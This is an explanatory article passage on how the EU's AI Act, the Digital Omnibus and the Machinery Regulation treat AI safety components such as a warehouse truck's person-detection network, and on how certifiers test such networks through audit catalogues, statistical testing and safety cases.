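Intertek also mentions that only a small share of AI systems keep learning in use. The share is probably even smaller for safety functions, since hardly any maker would let a truck change how it recognises people. On the narrow reading, Parliament and the member states would have created two almost empty categories. The broader reading therefore seems more convincing, but it isn't settled law. IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, reports that the Commission has released draft chapters of a guide to the regulation, and the Commission told its expert group that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A maker who relies on the narrow reading could learn years later that it had sold trucks without a compulsory examination.

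### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

Until July 2026, the EU's AI Act of 2024 was also due to cover the truck's network. The act imposes extra duties on high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in a product that needs third-party assessment. Annex I lists the product laws concerned. The duties apply directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A. For the laws in Section B, little of the act applies beyond the rule for classifying AI as high-risk, a rule on testing in real-world conditions and some final provisions.

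The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also obliges the Commission to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission must do this through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the member states, either of which can block it.

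| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties would have reached machinery under the original timetable |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the delegated act to apply, and the start of the high-risk duties for products still in Section A |

The argument for the move is that two laws made overlapping demands on one machine. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works to prevent workplace accidents, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. At the expert group's meeting in April 2025, Ireland had asked whether a machine would need two different certifiers, and the Commission had no definite answer.

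In an article for Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Digital Omnibus supports this, as it mentions three articles that let companies include AI checks in their existing procedures. The confederation describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise someone stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. Nobody can find out afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The confederation fears that the replacement rules will be late or weaker, and that workers will have less protection until those rules arrive.

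The confederation overstates the loss when it calls the delay a "two-year limbo". The high-risk duties had not started to apply to machinery, so workers lose a future protection, which under the original timetable would have begun in August 2027. The extra year comes from a postponement that also affects the other Section A products. The Machinery Regulation's Annex III already requires machines with self-evolving control systems to keep within their defined task and space, and to record data on safety-related decisions for a year, so the confederation also goes too far in claiming that the regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations.

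Its other worry, about the period before the delegated act applies, is better founded. Makers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until then, but standards can't create a legal duty that the law lacks. Those standards are also late, which is one reason the Digital Omnibus gives for postponing the high-risk duties. Reporting serious incidents may be the most important duty still to come, because rare dangers show up only in reports from many sites.

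The confederation also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" would exempt dangerous systems from the rules. The Digital Omnibus excludes AI used only for convenience, efficiency and similar purposes unrelated to safety, but it still covers any AI whose failure would endanger people. A network that detects people therefore clearly remains a safety component, and one that only steers should too.

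The dispute over fixed networks may leave a bigger gap. AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the machine also needs third-party assessment. If the Court of Justice decided that fixed networks don't evolve, and nothing else about the truck required third-party assessment, its network would not be high-risk. The requirements due in 2028 would then not apply to the network, even if the Commission had copied them faithfully from the AI Act.

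Even when they do apply, those requirements won't set a limit on how many people the truck may fail to detect. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, and sufficiently representative test data, but gives no figure for any of them.

### What a certifier examines

A machine in one of the six categories usually undergoes a type examination. A notified body, which is a certifier approved by a national authority, examines the technical documents and a sample of the machine. One notified body is Dancert, the Danish Technological Institute's certification body. The institute says it is among the few organisations in Europe approved to examine self-evolving safety functions, such as a camera that detects people around robots.

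The institute's public description doesn't list the tests it runs or the data it expects. The institute also advises companies on how to design such systems, so it has to keep its advisers separate from its examiners. Other notified bodies are still working out what to ask for. By April 2025 they had set up a working group on AI safety features.

TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian certification company, has published more about its approach. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the company's first audit catalogue, which covered only networks trained on labelled examples and uses where an error would do little harm. The company now develops the catalogue with two research institutes and a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI. The current white paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), describes three sets of criteria, one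 for secure software development, one for how well the system works, and one for ethics and data privacy.

The second set asks for the following evidence. For the truck, it would look roughly like this:

| Requirement | Evidence for the truck |
|---|---|
| A precise statistical definition of where the system will work | How often people crouch, carry boxes or step out in low sun in the warehouses where the truck will run |
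| Minimum performance that depends on the risk | At most one person missed in 10,000 |
| A statistical test on independent samples from that domain | 30,000 clean encounters, drawn at random from real use |

The auditors also look at the development team's competence, how it collected its data, and the plans for monitoring the system in use.

This comes closer than IEC 61508 to what Ladkin and Littlewood wanted, because the developer has to show that the finished network meets a numerical target. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) claimed that TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate was then the only one available that covered the quality of the final product as well as the development process. It added that even advanced developers find it very hard to document all this.

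The auditors have often found data leakage, a mistake in which information from the test data gets into the training. Suppose a developer films 1,000 encounters, takes 50 pictures from each, and sets aside a random fifth of the pictures for testing. Almost every person in the test pictures also appears in the training pictures, in the same clothes and the same light. The network can then score well by memorizing those people. The developer should have set aside whole encounters, and preferably whole warehouses.

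An independent auditor can also prevent a developer from testing many networks and submitting one that passed by luck. A network whose miss rate is exactly at the truck's limit has a 5% chance of handling 30,000 encounters without a miss. If a developer trains 20 such networks, gives each its own test and submits only the best, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have no misses. The auditor therefore needs to know about the failed attempts too, or run a fresh test on the version that will go on sale.

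However, an audit doesn't reduce the number of tests needed. A network that sorts faulty parts and is allowed to miss one in 20 needs only about 60 tests without an error, which any certifier can manage. The truck's network needs 500 times as many. The method was first used for low-risk tasks, where it works best. For the truck, it becomes practical only if a fence or scanner first lowers the reliability required of the network.

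Outsiders also can't check how strict the auditors are. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the catalogue is not public, so other auditors can't use it. The certificate is voluntary, so on its own it doesn't replace a type examination.

### Checklists and safety cases

An audit catalogue is a kind of checklist with the same questions for every applicant, so two auditors should reach similar answers and a small company knows what to prepare. That matters because about 98% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, according to the European Union's Machinery Regulation. But a checklist contains only what the people who wrote it thought of. If it has no question about people carrying mirrors, a truck that never recognises them can still meet every requirement.

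In a safety case, the maker instead uses evidence to argue for a claim about this particular machine. For the truck, the main claim might be that it misses at most one person per million hours. Three smaller claims would support it: people step into the truck's path once per 100 hours, the scanner fails to stop the truck for one in 1,000 of them, and the network then misses at most one in ten of those. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reader can see which one the conclusion depends on most.

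The licensing team for the Sizewell B power station could relax the software's target because it looked at the argument for the whole plant. If the team had used a checklist with the original figure, it could only have marked that item as failed.

One weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for it. The official inquiry found that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork and had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, which amounts to regarding it as proven in use.

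Makers can use both a checklist, to cover known problems such as data leakage, and a safety case, to connect the results. The assessor should then look for flaws in the safety case's argument. For the truck, the assessor should start with the claim about people the scanner fails to stop for, because the developer may have tested the network only on ordinary encounters. A checklist would not reveal this gap, since the scanner's test and the network's test would both be marked as done.
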